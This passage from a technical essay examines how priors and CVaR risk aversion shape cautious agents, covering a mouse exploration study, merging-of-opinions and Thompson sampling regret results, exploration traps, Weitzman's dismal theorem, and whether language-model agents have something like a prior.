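Checking every possible history would take too long, so the program simulates the more promising ones. Rigter and colleagues tested it on a betting game. The agent starts with 10 units of money and can bet 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10 units in each of six rounds, if it has enough. It doesn't know the chance of winning a round. Its prior for that chance is Beta(10/11, 1/11), which has a mean of 91 per cent. The table shows the agent's final money over 2,000 games.

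| Objective | Average | Average of the worst 20% | Average of the worst 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 59.36 | 17.07 | 0.00 |
| CVaR with α = 0.2 | 46.84 | 20.09 | 0.00 |
| CVaR with α = 0.03 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 9.98 |

The most risk-averse agent hardly bets at all. It gives up an average gain of about 49 units to avoid losing its 10 units in the worst games.

Another agent in the test also used α = 0.03 but treated the average chance of winning as the known chance. In its worst 3 per cent of games it lost everything. If the chance of winning were known to be 10/11, six straight losses would have a probability below 1 in 1.7 million. Under the agent's prior, which allows that the game may be heavily stacked against it, the probability is about 1.9 per cent. A risk-averse objective is therefore not enough if the agent discards its uncertainty about the model before it plans.

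In a driving task with unknown road speeds, the same program with α = 0.03 raised the average of the worst 3 per cent of returns from 5.56 to 23.51 but lowered the overall average from 50.16 to 29.56. Rigter and colleagues drew the true conditions in both tasks from the agent's own prior, so these results don't show what happens when the prior is wrong. Their method also scales poorly and cannot handle complicated priors, because it must calculate a posterior at every point in the search.

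### Risk aversion as a set of pessimistic beliefs

If maximising CVaR amounts to planning against an imaginary adversary who distorts the probabilities, risk aversion looks much like pessimistic belief, which is a problem for the view that caution belongs in the objective.

The connection comes from a second way to write CVaR, its dual form. Let p(ω) be the probability of outcome ω and Z(ω) its return, and let ξ(ω) be the factor by which somebody changes that probability. Then

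CVaR_α(Z) = min over ξ of Σ ξ(ω) × p(ω) × Z(ω)

where every ξ(ω) lies between 0 and 1/α, and the new probabilities ξ(ω) × p(ω) sum to one.

To make the average as low as possible under these rules, we multiply the probability of the worst outcome by the maximum of 1/α, then do the same for the next worst, and so on. The new probabilities add up to 1 once we have done this for outcomes whose original probabilities total α, because α × 1/α = 1. All better outcomes therefore get a probability of zero. The result is the average over the worst fraction α, which is the definition of CVaR. *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (2026) gives the same factor for returns that vary continuously, namely 1/α in the worst tail and zero everywhere else.

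In the earlier plan with returns of −10, 2 and 6, setting α to 0.1 allows each probability to be multiplied by up to ten. The probability of −10 rises from 5 to 50 per cent, the other 50 per cent goes to the return of 2, and the average is −4, as before.

Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, used the dual form to connect CVaR with errors in the agent's model, and *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2024) relies on it to link risk-averse learning with worst-case planning. Rigter and colleagues extend the result to an agent with a prior over models. The adversary multiplies the prior probability of a model by δ and the probability of each step within that model by ξ₁, ξ₂ and so on, and the only limit on the size of the changes is

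δ × ξ₁ × ξ₂ × … ≤ 1/α

With α = 0.1, the taxi could plan as if a day of heavy traffic were five times as likely as it believes, and as if bad luck at the lights on such a day were twice as likely. An agent with accurate beliefs and a CVaR objective therefore acts as if it had a more pessimistic prior.

In some cases, a risk-averse agent behaves exactly like a risk-neutral agent with a more pessimistic prior. Consider two agents in the 999-loss example that look one step ahead. One has a Beta(1,99) prior, with a mean harm probability of 1 per cent, and maximises CVaR with α = 0.1. The other has a Beta(10,90) prior, with a mean of 10 per cent, and maximises the ordinary average. After n safe observations, the risk-averse agent's mean is 1/(100 + n), and it acts once this falls below 0.0001. The risk-neutral agent's mean is 10/(100 + n), and it acts once this falls below 0.001. Both first act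 after 9,901 safe observations, so an observer who saw only this record could not tell which agent was which.

But CVaR corresponds to a set of pessimistic beliefs, as in maxmin expected utility, rather than a single pessimistic prior. The agent picks the least favourable belief in the set separately for each action. Suppose the two agents agree about taking the action, and somebody offers them a ticket that pays 1 unit if the action does harm. The agent with the pessimistic prior would pay up to 0.1 units, because it thinks harm has a 10 per cent chance. The risk-averse agent would pay nothing, because the worst tenth of cases for the ticket contains only cases without harm.

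Because CVaR can multiply a world model's probability by at most 1/α, a designer who relies on it still needs a prior that gives serious dangers enough weight. A dangerous world model with a prior probability of zero stays at zero, and with α = 0.1, one with a prior probability of one in a million rises to at most one in 100,000.

### Choices do not fix both probabilities and values

Economists have known of a related problem for decades. Many theories infer a person's beliefs from the bets they accept, which works only if an outcome is worth the same to them whatever else happens. But money, for instance, may be worth more or less to someone who has just been injured. If the value of an outcome can depend on the state of the world, ordinary choices don't reveal beliefs and values separately.

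Mononen, in *State Dependent Utility and Ambiguity*, gives the example of health insurance. Somebody who buys a policy may think an injury is likely, or may think it is unlikely but would be very bad. Let u_I and u_H be the values of the policy's payouts when injured and when healthy, and suppose the buyer thinks each state has a probability of one half. For any other probability p strictly between 0 and 1,

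0.5 × u_I + 0.5 × u_H = p × (0.5/p × u_I) + (1 − p) × (0.5/(1 − p) × u_H)

The terms in brackets are new values for the same payouts. A person with the new probability and the new values makes the same choices as the original buyer, so observers cannot distinguish the two with any amount of data on insurance purchases.

The same reasoning applies to the valve. One agent puts the chance of harm at 1 in 1,000, the loss at 999, and the gain from a safe outcome at 1. Another puts the chance at 1 in 100, the loss at 99.9, and the gain at about 1.009. The two agents value every plan equally. Neither needs to be risk-averse, so this problem arises even in orthodox expected utility theory, without CVaR.

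Mononen illustrates why the difference matters with a campaign to get people to wear seat belts. The campaign should give people information if they think only reckless drivers have accidents, but better belts would help more if they find the belts uncomfortable. Designers who want to make an agent less timid face the same choice between supplying evidence and changing its objective.

Several theorists have looked for extra information that would settle the question. In *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983) add the choices a person would make if the states had certain hypothetical probabilities. If the person's values stay the same in the hypothetical case, these choices help to reveal them. *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices* objects that the hypothetical probabilities are arbitrary, so the method does not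 guarantee a unique answer, and develops an alternative set of axioms that does.

Mononen finds that when people don't follow expected utility theory, an observer can work out both their values and their set of probabilities from their choices, if that set leaves the relative likelihood of every pair of relevant states uncertain. For example, an extremely cautious insurance buyer judges each policy by the worse of two states, being injured or being healthy. This buyer chooses the amount of insurance that makes the two states equally good, so the purchase reveals where their values are equal. An agent that plans for the worst case can therefore be easier to interpret than one that follows expected utility theory.

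For a CVaR agent, though, an observer who knows the set can't always infer the prior behind it. Suppose one agent assigns a harm a probability of 1 per cent and has α = 0.1, and another assigns it 2 per cent and has α = 0.2. For both, the distorted probability of harm can lie anywhere between 0 and 10 per cent. The two agents therefore accept the same bets on whether the harm occurs, although the second thinks it twice as likely as the first does.

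### A study of 26 mice

Shen and Dayan (2025) tried to measure both sources of caution in the same animals in *Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes*, the final version of their mouse study. They used data from an experiment that Akiti and colleagues published in 2022, in which the mice already knew the arena and only the object was new. A visit began when a mouse came within 7 centimetres of the object. The visit was cautious if the mouse's nose stayed closer to the object than its tail throughout, and confident if its tail came closer than its nose at any point.

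All the mice began with cautious visits. Shen and Dayan classed 12 as brave because they became confident, spent a lot of time at the object and later lost some interest. Five intermediate mice became confident but did not lose interest. The other nine, classed as timid, never became confident during the experiment.

The model treats a mouse as a Bayesian planner that can stay in a safe "nest" or visit the object for two, three or four steps. The mouse imagines that a predator may detect it, and that the danger grows the longer it stays. If θⱼ is the chance of detection at step j for a mouse that has escaped notice until then, the chance of detection by step τ is

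h_τ = 1 − (1 − θ₁)(1 − θ₂) … (1 − θ_τ)

The first step is safe, so θ₁ is 0. If θ₂, θ₃ and θ₄ are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the total risk is 20 per cent for a two-step visit, 44 per cent for three steps and 72 per cent for four. Each θ after the first has a Beta prior with its own mean and spread, and a wider spread makes the prior more flexible. Surviving a short visit lowers the expected risk of longer ones too, because they include the same early steps.

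Two other parameters describe curiosity, which falls while the mouse is at the object and slowly recovers. The last parameter, α, sets how risk-averse the mouse is. Shen and Dayan use a nested form of CVaR that applies α at each step, partly because it is easier to compute. The same α produces more risk aversion in this form than in ordinary CVaR. With α = 0.5, ordinary CVaR can at most double the probability of three bad steps in a row, while the nested form can multiply it by up to eight.

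For each mouse, Shen and Dayan simulated the model with many combinations of parameters and kept those that best matched its behaviour. The expected chance of detection on the shortest visits was similar across the three groups, averaging 22 per cent for brave mice, 26 per cent for intermediate mice and 28 per cent for timid mice. The timid mice's greater fear appeared mainly in the fits for longer visits, and they also had lower values of α. In the model, a timid mouse's curiosity runs low before it has made enough visits to overcome its prior.

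But Shen and Dayan could not tell from the fits how much of a mouse's timidity came from its prior and how much from risk aversion. A mouse with a pessimistic prior and little risk aversion behaved much like one with a more optimistic prior and more risk aversion, and this trade-off appeared in the fits for every mouse. When they made all the mice risk-neutral and varied only the priors, the model fitted the full range of behaviour equally well.

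Giving all the mice the same prior and varying only their risk aversion, α, could not reproduce the differences between them. For example, some mice became confident but never made the longest visits. In the model, that requires a specific fear of long visits, whereas lowering α delays confidence in general. This favours the prior as an explanation of the detailed differences, but the comparison is uneven because the prior has six adjustable numbers and risk aversion has one.

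Shen and Dayan also checked their method on simulated mice whose true parameters they knew. The method recovered the two curiosity parameters well. For α and the mean of the prior for the shortest visits, its average estimates were worse than guessing the average value for every mouse. It did recover the flexibility of that prior, so the data contain some information about how fast a mouse updates its beliefs, but they can't separate its initial fear from its attitude to risk. Part of the difficulty may be the small amount of data per animal, since the model has nine parameters and the fit for each mouse used only four or five summary figures.

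A further experiment shows how this ambiguity can mislead. Nine other mice encountered a familiar object in a new setting. Eight of them behaved like the bravest mice in the main experiment, and the fits gave them lower expectations of danger and less risk aversion than the other brave mice. The lower expectations are easy to explain, because these mice already knew the object. The lower risk aversion would be surprising if risk aversion is a stable trait, and Shen and Dayan say they cannot verify that it really differed.

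### What the mice can show about artificial agents

The estimates don't carry over to machines, and a mouse may not calculate probabilities. Shen and Dayan accept that it could instead follow ready-made habits that lead to the same behaviour. Akiti and colleagues explained the original data with a simpler kind of learning, without planning, and one reviewer of Shen and Dayan's study pointed out that such a simple task allows many explanations.

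The ambiguity carries over to artificial agents because it comes from the mathematics of CVaR, not from anything specific to mice. It matters most for agents whose beliefs and objectives are hidden. If a designer has written a prior and a value of α into a program, anyone with the code can read both. A trained neural network has no part labelled "prior", so somebody who observes only its actions faces much the same problem as Shen and Dayan did with mice. But engineers can copy a network, return it to an earlier state and test it thousands of times, and researchers have begun to change language models' beliefs directly to see how their behaviour changes.

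### Tests that could separate the two

The simplest test is to supply evidence of safety and see whether caution fades. In theory, experience gradually overrides a prior, while risk aversion continues to affect choices after the agent has learned everything it can. But the test can distinguish the two only if some risk remains. The two agents that waited for 9,901 safe observations would behave identically throughout the test if the action never did harm. Similarly, the mice's arena had no predator. Shen and Dayan's model predicts that even the most timid mouse would eventually become confident, though this might take a very long time.

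If the action does harm once in 2,000 attempts, the two agents will eventually behave differently. The agent with the pessimistic prior eventually learns the true rate, which is below its threshold of 1 in 1,000, and acts. The risk-averse agent continues to refuse because its threshold is 1 in 10,000. A single harmful outcome would make their behavior differ sooner, because it doubles the risk-averse agent's count of harms, from 1 to 2, but raises the other agent's count only from 10 to 11.

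Fading caution is also weaker evidence that the prior caused it when the agent is averse only to uncertainty about the model. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies an agent that applies CVaR to its posterior over models but uses the ordinary average within each model. The gap between its cautious estimate of a policy's value and the true value shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of observations, so four times as much data cuts the gap by about half. This agent's caution fades even though part of it comes from the objective. The test can therefore show that an agent is averse to risks it understands well, but it cannot show that fading caution came from the prior.

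An observer could find out more quickly by offering the agent a gamble with known odds, such as a draw from an urn whose contents it can inspect. A pessimistic prior about valves wouldn't affect the agent's choice about the urn, but risk aversion would. By repeating the offer with different odds, the observer could estimate α and then work out the beliefs behind the agent's other choices. This assumes that the agent trusts the stated odds and treats risks from the urn and the valves alike.

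Observers can also ask for forecasts apart from actions. An agent that puts the chance of harm at 1 per cent but refuses an action that would be worthwhile at that probability owes its caution to its objective. However, the request has to keep the forecast separate from the objective. Suppose the designers penalise an agent by the square of its forecasting error, and the agent chooses its forecast r to do as well as possible in the worst tenth of cases. If it believes harm has a 1 per cent chance, its average penalty in those cases is

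0.1 × (1 − r)² + 0.9 × r²

This is smallest at r = 0.1, so the agent forecasts a 10 per cent chance of harm. An agent with a pessimistic prior and no risk aversion gives the same forecast because it believes the chance of harm is 10 per cent. The designers would do better to read the forecast from the part of the system that holds the agent's beliefs, or to train a separate forecaster to minimise its ordinary average error.

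The table compares the two agents on all these tests.

| Test | Beta(1,99) prior, CVaR with α = 0.1 | Beta(10,90) prior, risk-neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Safe observations before it first acts | 9,901 | 9,901 |
| The same, if one harmful outcome also occurs | 19,900 | 10,900 |
| Gamble with a known 1 in 2,000 chance of losing 999, otherwise gaining 1 | Refuses | Accepts |
| Most it would pay at the start for a ticket worth 1 if harm occurs | 0 | 0.1 |
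| Initial forecast, read directly from its beliefs | 1% | 10% |
| Initial forecast, chosen to serve its objective | 10% | 10% |

Animals cannot report a forecast, so Shen and Dayan suggest testing them in a series of different environments. They argue that one arena is not enough because it is hard to convince an animal that a place will never change, so a mouse may have good reason to stay wary. Forcing a mouse to stay near the object would also help test the model, which predicts that the mouse would learn the true level of danger faster and become confident sooner.

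## Does experience correct a bad prior in time?

An observer can test where an agent's caution comes from by supplying evidence until the prior stops mattering. If ordinary experience always had the same effect, and quickly, it would matter little whether the prior came from a formal rule, an expert or a worst-case argument. A well-known theorem guarantees that experience eventually has this effect for reasoners who only observe the world. The guarantee is weaker for an agent that chooses what to try, and in neither case does it limit how long the correction takes.

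### Merging of opinions

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the theorem in 1962. Suppose two people with different priors watch the same endless stream of data. After each observation, compare the probabilities that they give to every possible future event. The largest difference is the total variation distance:

d(P, Q) = max over events D of |P(D) − Q(D)|

Blackwell and Dubins showed that this distance shrinks to zero, so the two people end up agreeing about everything still to come.

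The theorem requires absolute continuity. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) defines Q as absolutely continuous with respect to P if every event that has probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q. According to QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, the predictions of P and Q then merge with probability 1 under Q, and if P is also absolutely continuous with respect to Q, they merge with probability 1 under P too. When Q is the true process and P is an agent's mixture of hypotheses, Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P if the mixture gives the truth any weight.

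*Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that absolute continuity is essentially necessary for merging. The condition requires more than agreement about which finite records are possible. In Leike's example, one person is certain that a coin lands heads a third of the time, and another is certain that it does so two thirds of the time. Both give some probability to every finite run of tosses, so no record ever proves either of them wrong. But their predictions never merge, because they disagree about the long-run frequency. *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) points out that, on a Bayesian reading, the theorem describes what a forecaster believes will happen to the two sets of forecasts.

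For an agent that worries about rare harm, the difference between such a belief and an outside guarantee can be large. Suppose an action is perfectly safe, but the agent starts with either a uniform or a Jeffreys prior over its probability of harm. After 1,000 safe observations, the uniform prior gives a 50 per cent chance of at least one harmful outcome in the next 1,000 trials, and the Jeffreys prior gives 29 per cent. After a million safe observations, the figures are the same for the next million trials. The disagreement persists because both priors give zero probability to the hypothesis that the action never does harm, and the theorem does not cover anything with probability zero. Adding that hypothesis to both priors, with any positive weight, would make their predictions converge.

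The theorem also gives no rate of convergence. Leike notes that, even for a perfectly regular sequence, a universal predictor's doubt about the next symbol shrinks more slowly than any computable function that tends to zero. This slowness is harmless when a wrong guess loses little, but an agent with 999 units to lose may need the doubt to be very small.

### Agents learn about the actions they take

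Leike proves a version of the result for agents. Let μ be the true environment, ξ the agent's mixture and π the policy it follows. If the mixture gives μ some weight, then as the history h grows,

V(π, ξ, h) − V(π, μ, h) → 0

where V is the expected discounted reward from that point on. The agent learns what its own policy is worth. It need not learn what any other policy is worth, so it may never discover that a policy it rejected was better. The dogmatic prior is the extreme case, since the agent can predict the results of obedience perfectly while staying wrong about disobedience. A good forecasting record is therefore no sign that an agent has got over a bad prior.

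Planning ahead does not remove the problem. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, give an example with two actions. The familiar action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or else gives 0 forever. The agent assigns a prior probability of 1/2 to the second action always giving 0, 1/4 to it giving 1 from the first step, and the remaining 1/4 across later starting steps. It discounts rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step.

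At the start, trying the unfamiliar action once is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for leaving it alone, so the agent should explore. But suppose it tries the action at step 100 and gets nothing. The probability of "never" rises to 102/103, and another attempt is worth at most

(102/103) × 0.45 + (1/103) × 1 ≈ 0.455

which is below 0.5. The agent stops trying, and since it then learns nothing more, the calculation stays the same at every later step. If the action starts paying at step 200, the agent earns half of what it could for ever after. It has made no error of reasoning.

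### Timid and reckless mistakes

An overconfident agent does get evidence, but at a price. In the 999-loss example, suppose the action does harm once in 200 attempts, five times the rate at which it is worth taking. An agent with a Beta(1,9999) prior acts at once. After k harmful outcomes in n attempts, its estimate reaches the threshold of 0.001 when

(1 + k) / (10,000 + n) ≥ 0.001, which is the same as 1000k − n ≥ 9,000

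The left side of the second inequality is the agent's net loss so far. However the harms are spaced, the agent must lose 9,000 units before it changes its mind, which takes about 2,250 attempts on average. The loss from its overconfidence is limited if it can survive losing that much, but with reserves of only 5,000 units it always goes bankrupt before it learns enough to stop.

Now suppose the action is safe. The one-step agent with the uniform prior, which never acts without outside evidence, gives up 1 unit at every step. After 9,000 steps it has missed as much as the overconfident agent had to lose, and the total keeps growing. Over a long enough life, the timid agent therefore loses more, provided that the overconfident agent would have survived to learn from its errors.

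### How much a bad prior can cost

Thompson sampling is a useful test of how fast an exploring agent recovers from a bad prior. The agent draws a hypothesis from its posterior and acts as if it were true, so it occasionally tries an unpromising option as long as some hypothesis favours it. *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling* (Liu and Li, 2015) measures the effect of a bad prior by regret, the total reward lost compared with always choosing the best option. If the true hypothesis has prior probability p and the agent makes T choices, its worst-case regret grows in proportion to √(T/p), so making p 100 times smaller makes the worst case ten times larger.

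They show that regret can be this high with a problem that has two options and two hypotheses. Option 2 pays 1 unit half the time under both hypotheses. Option 1 pays with probability ½ + Δ under the true hypothesis and ½ − Δ under the false one. Only option 1 gives any evidence, and the agent chooses it with a probability equal to its current belief in the truth. The gap is

Δ = 1 / √(8pT)

With a much larger gap, a few trials would reveal the truth, and with a much smaller one the mistake would cost little.

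For p = 0.01 and T = 10,000, the gap is about 0.035, so option 1 gives a reward 53.5 per cent of the time, while the agent mostly believes that it does so 46.5 per cent of the time. At first the agent tries option 1 about once in 100 steps. Bringing the two hypotheses to even odds takes about 460 trials of option 1 on average, which would take 46,000 steps at the starting rate. The agent tries option 1 more often as favourable evidence builds up, but early bad luck makes it try less often.

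Liu and Li prove that the regret is at least √(T/p) / (168√2), which is about 4.2 units here. Never trying option 1 would give a regret of 354, so the true figure lies between the two, and the bound is more useful for showing how regret scales than for estimating its size. If p is as small as 1/T, the minimum becomes T/238, which grows in proportion to T. With a good prior, where the false hypothesis starts with a small probability q, the worst-case regret grows only as √(qT). For q = 0.01 and T = 10,000, √(qT) is 10, compared with 1,000 for √(T/p) under the bad prior.

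Better-known results appear to contradict this, showing that Thompson sampling's regret per step falls to zero under any prior that rules nothing out. Cai, Namkoong and colleagues (2024) explain the difference in *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data*. The better-known results hold for a fixed problem as the run gets longer, whereas in the worst-case results the hardest problem can change with the length of the run. A designer who knows how long an agent will run but not which problem it will face has more reason to look at the worst case.

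Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, consider many short tasks instead of a single long one. Nature draws each task from a true prior P, but the agent uses a different prior P′. Compared with an agent that uses P, its expected loss of reward over a task is at most

2H² × TV × B

H is the number of steps in the task, TV is the total variation distance between the two priors, and B is the largest possible difference in average reward between the best and the worst action. H is squared because the wrong prior can change the agent's choice at each of the H steps, and each changed choice alters the data the agent uses for all later choices.

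An agent can lose at most H × B in a task, by taking the worst action every time, so the bound is informative only when TV is below 1/(2H). With H = 100, the priors must differ by less than 0.005. The uniform and Jeffreys priors for a single unknown probability differ by about 0.21, so the bound is uninformative for tasks of three or more steps. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that, for the least favourable priors, no bound of this kind can be better by more than a constant factor. They add that the usual reassurance, that a prior needs only a "grain of truth", is of little use to a news site that can make only a handful of recommendations before a new reader leaves.

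Cai and colleagues instead measure the error in the prior by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between the true prior's probabilities and the agent's. Their bound doesn't worsen with time. With two actions and rewards between 0 and 1, the extra regret per step is at most the square root of the divergence, so a divergence of 0.0001 adds at most 0.01 per step, or 1 unit over 100 steps. Two priors that far apart can have a total variation distance of 0.007, at which the 2021 bound is already uninformative. But the divergence is infinite if the agent's prior excludes something that can happen.

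The extra regret per step in this bound does not fall as the agent gains experience, and Cai and colleagues construct an example in which the regret persists. It persists because the agent neglects actions that look hopeless, but the same neglect makes a good prior valuable. If an action's prior probability of being the best is below 1/T, Thompson sampling with a correct prior tries it less than once in T steps on average, which saves a lot of time when there are thousands of actions.

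### When every hypothesis is wrong

These bounds assume that the agent's hypotheses include the truth. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, Chen and Qian, 2026) analyzes Thompson sampling when they don't. With two actions and two false theories that recommend different actions, there are three main possibilities. If one theory fits better whichever action the agent takes, the agent settles on that theory. If each theory fits better than the other under the action it recommends, the agent settles on one of them, and which one depends on chance. If each theory fits worse than the other under the action it recommends, the agent switches between them forever.

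They illustrate this with a monopolist who is wrong about how strongly price affects demand. Suppose the firm believes that average sales at price p are either 12 − p or 8 − p. Revenue would be highest at a price of 6 under the optimistic theory and 4 under the pessimistic one. The table shows two ways both theories could be false.

| True average sales | Sales at a price of 4 (theories predict 8 or 4) | Sales at a price of 6 (theories predict 6 or 2) | Long-run result |
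|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5 − 1.5p | 6.5, closer to the optimistic theory | 3.5, closer to the pessimistic theory | Keeps switching prices |
| 7.5 − 0.5p | 5.5, closer to the pessimistic theory | 4.5, closer to the optimistic theory | Settles on one price for good |

In the first case, a price of 4 brings in 26 units on average and a price of 6 brings in 21, but the firm keeps returning to the higher price however much data it has. In the second, a price of 6 brings in 27 units on average and a price of 4 brings in 22. If early sales happen to favour the pessimistic theory strongly enough, the firm permanently charges 4 and earns 5 units less per round on average than it could.

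A cautious agent is vulnerable to the same kind of lock-in. If a theory implies that the agent should avoid something, it can fit the data collected during that avoidance better than a rival theory does, even when both are false.

*Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, 2025) shows that fast learning does not guarantee good decisions. The posterior moves exponentially quickly towards a set of theories that no rival beats under every action, but the guaranteed upper bound on average regret need not shrink with time. In Dai's simulations, the most probable theory kept changing, although the agent's average regret stayed fairly close to that of an agent with the right model. A false model can therefore do little harm or a great deal, depending on whether its errors affect the choice of action.

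### Traps

Regret bounds usually also assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes. Leike explains that without this assumption, no agent can make its regret grow more slowly than time in every environment. For example, an agent may have to choose between two doors. In one version of this world, the left door leads to a reward of 1 at every step for ever and the right door to a reward of 0. In the other version, the doors are reversed. However the agent chooses, even at random, its expected regret over T steps is at least T/2 in one of the two versions. A prior that favours the correct door would lead the agent to choose it, but the agent has no evidence before it chooses and cannot go back afterwards, so experience cannot correct a prior that favours the wrong door in time.

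Leike proves that an asymptotically optimal agent's regret grows more slowly than time if the agent can always recover and its discounting meets some mild conditions. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, its policy eventually becomes as good as the best policy available from its current situation. This requirement is weak enough that an agent in a trap meets it, because no policy would do better there.

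Cohen and colleagues proved that even this modest goal has severe consequences in a dangerous world. For any event, such as the agent's destruction, an agent with the strong form of asymptotic optimality will, with probability 1, either cause the event or reach a point after which it has no recognisable opportunity to cause it. The theorem assumes that no course of action leads to nearly perfect rewards for ever. They describe an agent that has lost every recognisable opportunity to destroy itself as incapacitated, since a capable agent in the real world normally has the means to do so.

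The proof starts with an action that the agent has tried and then given up. Some computable environment matches the true one so far, but gives perfect rewards forever if the agent tries the action once more. An asymptotically optimal agent has to do well in that environment too, and it has no evidence that it isn't in it, so it must try the action again. The same argument applies each time the agent gives up the action, so it must keep returning to it forever. This reasoning also covers any computable sequence of actions, including one whose chance of destroying the agent never falls below some fixed level. If that chance is 1 in 1,000 each time, the agent has a 63 per cent chance of destruction within 1,000 tries and a 99.995 per cent chance within 10,000.

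Cohen and colleagues prove a similar result for agents that become optimal only on average over time, which include Thompson sampling and Lattimore's BayesExp. The result does not apply to AIXI, which may stop exploring and so is not asymptotically optimal. They consider AIXI's caution reasonable; one of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, but never tried it.

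The theorem does not specify when an agent will make the fatal attempt. These agents explore less often as they learn, so one could finish its useful life long before then. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that "incapacitated" also covers harmless cases, such as a chess program, which cannot destroy itself but has lost nothing. The result is alarming for an agent that runs for a long time, keeps its access to real dangers and cannot rule out any computable world. Human knowledge can remove the last condition by ruling out worlds in which jumping off a cliff brings endless rewards.

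Cohen and colleagues prefer to give up on asymptotic optimality. Like the pessimistic agent, their agent Mentee leaves exploration to a mentor and in the limit does at least as well as the mentor. It calls on the mentor more often when it expects to learn more from doing so. In a small simulated world with irreversible mistakes and a weak mentor, Mentee did better than both the mentor and the asymptotically optimal agents.

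### Rare catastrophes and the dismal theorem

A decision may still depend on the prior, even with abundant data, when the worst outcomes are bad enough. The economist Martin Weitzman argued this in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) and called the result a dismal theorem.

Let C be future consumption relative to today's, and y its logarithm. Weitzman assumes that y follows a bell curve whose spread nobody knows. People have n past observations and a prior for the spread s that is proportional to s^(−k). Averaging over the possible spreads gives a Student t-distribution, which has fatter tails than a bell curve. Far below zero, its density falls roughly as

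|y|^(−(n + k))

Weitzman uses a standard utility function under which an extra unit of consumption is worth C^(−η), or e^(η|y|) when y is negative. The expected value of an extra unit of future consumption therefore includes

∫ e^(η|y|) × |y|^(−(n + k)) dy

over ever larger disasters. A larger n makes the tail thinner, but an exponential eventually outgrows any power, so the integral is infinite for every n. Taken literally, society should give up almost everything today for a little more safety later. If people knew the spread exactly, the tail would be that of a bell curve and the answer would be finite. The infinity comes from spreads so large that no record of ordinary years could exclude them, and their weight depends on the prior.

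In a simpler case, suppose utility is −1/C (η = 2), where C is consumption as a fraction of today's level. Consumption has a 1 in 1,000 chance of falling to 10 per cent of today's level and a 1 in 10,000 chance of falling to 1 per cent, with each further tenfold fall ten times less likely. The utility lost is 9 units at the first level, 99 at the second and 999 at the third, so every level adds about 0.01 to the expected loss. If consumption cannot fall below 1 per cent, the total is 0.019. If it can fall to a millionth, the total is 0.059, and with no floor it is infinite. Data on ordinary fluctuations do not show where the floor is. Weitzman sets a floor based on the value people place on their lives, but the answer then depends heavily on that value.

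William Nordhaus replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and the value of extra consumption grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. People with such preferences would pay almost anything to remove a tiny chance of extinction from any cause, including an asteroid, but real societies do not. Nordhaus accepts that the choice of distribution matters, but denies that the theorem rules out ordinary cost-benefit analysis in most cases.

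In *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks* (2013), Antony Millner finds that the objections to the fat tail apply only to Weitzman's original set-up, which can be fixed by extending it. He finds the objection to the utility function stronger, but even if each person's utility is limited, some ways of adding up individual welfare still make a catastrophe infinitely bad for society. Millner concludes that economists have to decide how to value catastrophes, including those that change how many people exist, and proposes a measure of welfare that gives catastrophes less weight.

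For artificial agents, the reply about utility is often enough to answer Weitzman, because designers usually keep rewards within fixed limits, which makes the expected loss finite. A weaker form of his point still holds. The number of safe observations that an agent with a uniform prior needs grows in proportion to the possible loss, so an agent that could lose a billion units needs about a billion observations. By the same arithmetic, the number of failure-free miles that a driverless car needs depends on the prior. With bounded rewards, enough evidence would always settle the question, but collecting enough evidence about a rare disaster may take longer than a human lifetime.

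### Where experience can be trusted

It is most reasonable to expect experience to correct a bad prior in weather forecasting and similar tasks, where new data arrive whatever the forecaster does. It is also reasonable for a website that tests headlines on millions of readers, because a bad headline loses a few clicks and the site can keep giving unpopular options a small share of its traffic. Even then, the number of trials must be large compared with 1/p, and the site's theories must be close enough to the truth for it to choose the right headline.

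Experience can't be relied on to correct a bad prior in time when a first attempt could destroy a chemical plant, or when an action's harm is too rare or too delayed to appear in the records. Running longer does not help an agent that refuses such an action, and the evidence may come too late for one that takes it. The designer has to get the prior right, limit what the agent can do, or find someone else to supply the evidence.

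Many real tasks fall between these extremes because small failures give warning of large ones. An operator who raises the pressure in a tank by 1 per cent at a time may see a seal start to leak well before the tank bursts. An agent can also learn from such warnings if its prior links leaks to bursts, as it might link two valves from the same factory.

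## Do these results apply to trained language-model agents?

The agents in these theorems start with a prior that somebody has written down, but nobody writes one down for an agent built on a language model. Its developers train a neural network to predict text, adjust it with further training, and let it act by writing commands. The theory could still describe such an agent if training leaves the network with something that works like a prior.

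### Expectations learned from text

Pretraining, the first stage of training, adjusts the network to assign a high probability to each next word in a huge body of text. The network can then assign a probability to any continuation, including the next line of a report on a valve that nobody has opened. Where the text doesn't determine the answer, the network's design and training method make some answers more probable than others, as Christiano argued.

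A language model can also learn from examples in its prompt while its internal settings stay fixed. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, treat this as approximate Bayesian updating. Documents usually keep to one subject and style, so a network that predicts them well has to infer what kind of document it is reading. If c is a kind of document, then

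P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | prompt, c) × P(c | prompt)

where the sum runs over all kinds. The last factor is a posterior, and the prior behind it depends on how common each kind of document was in the training text.

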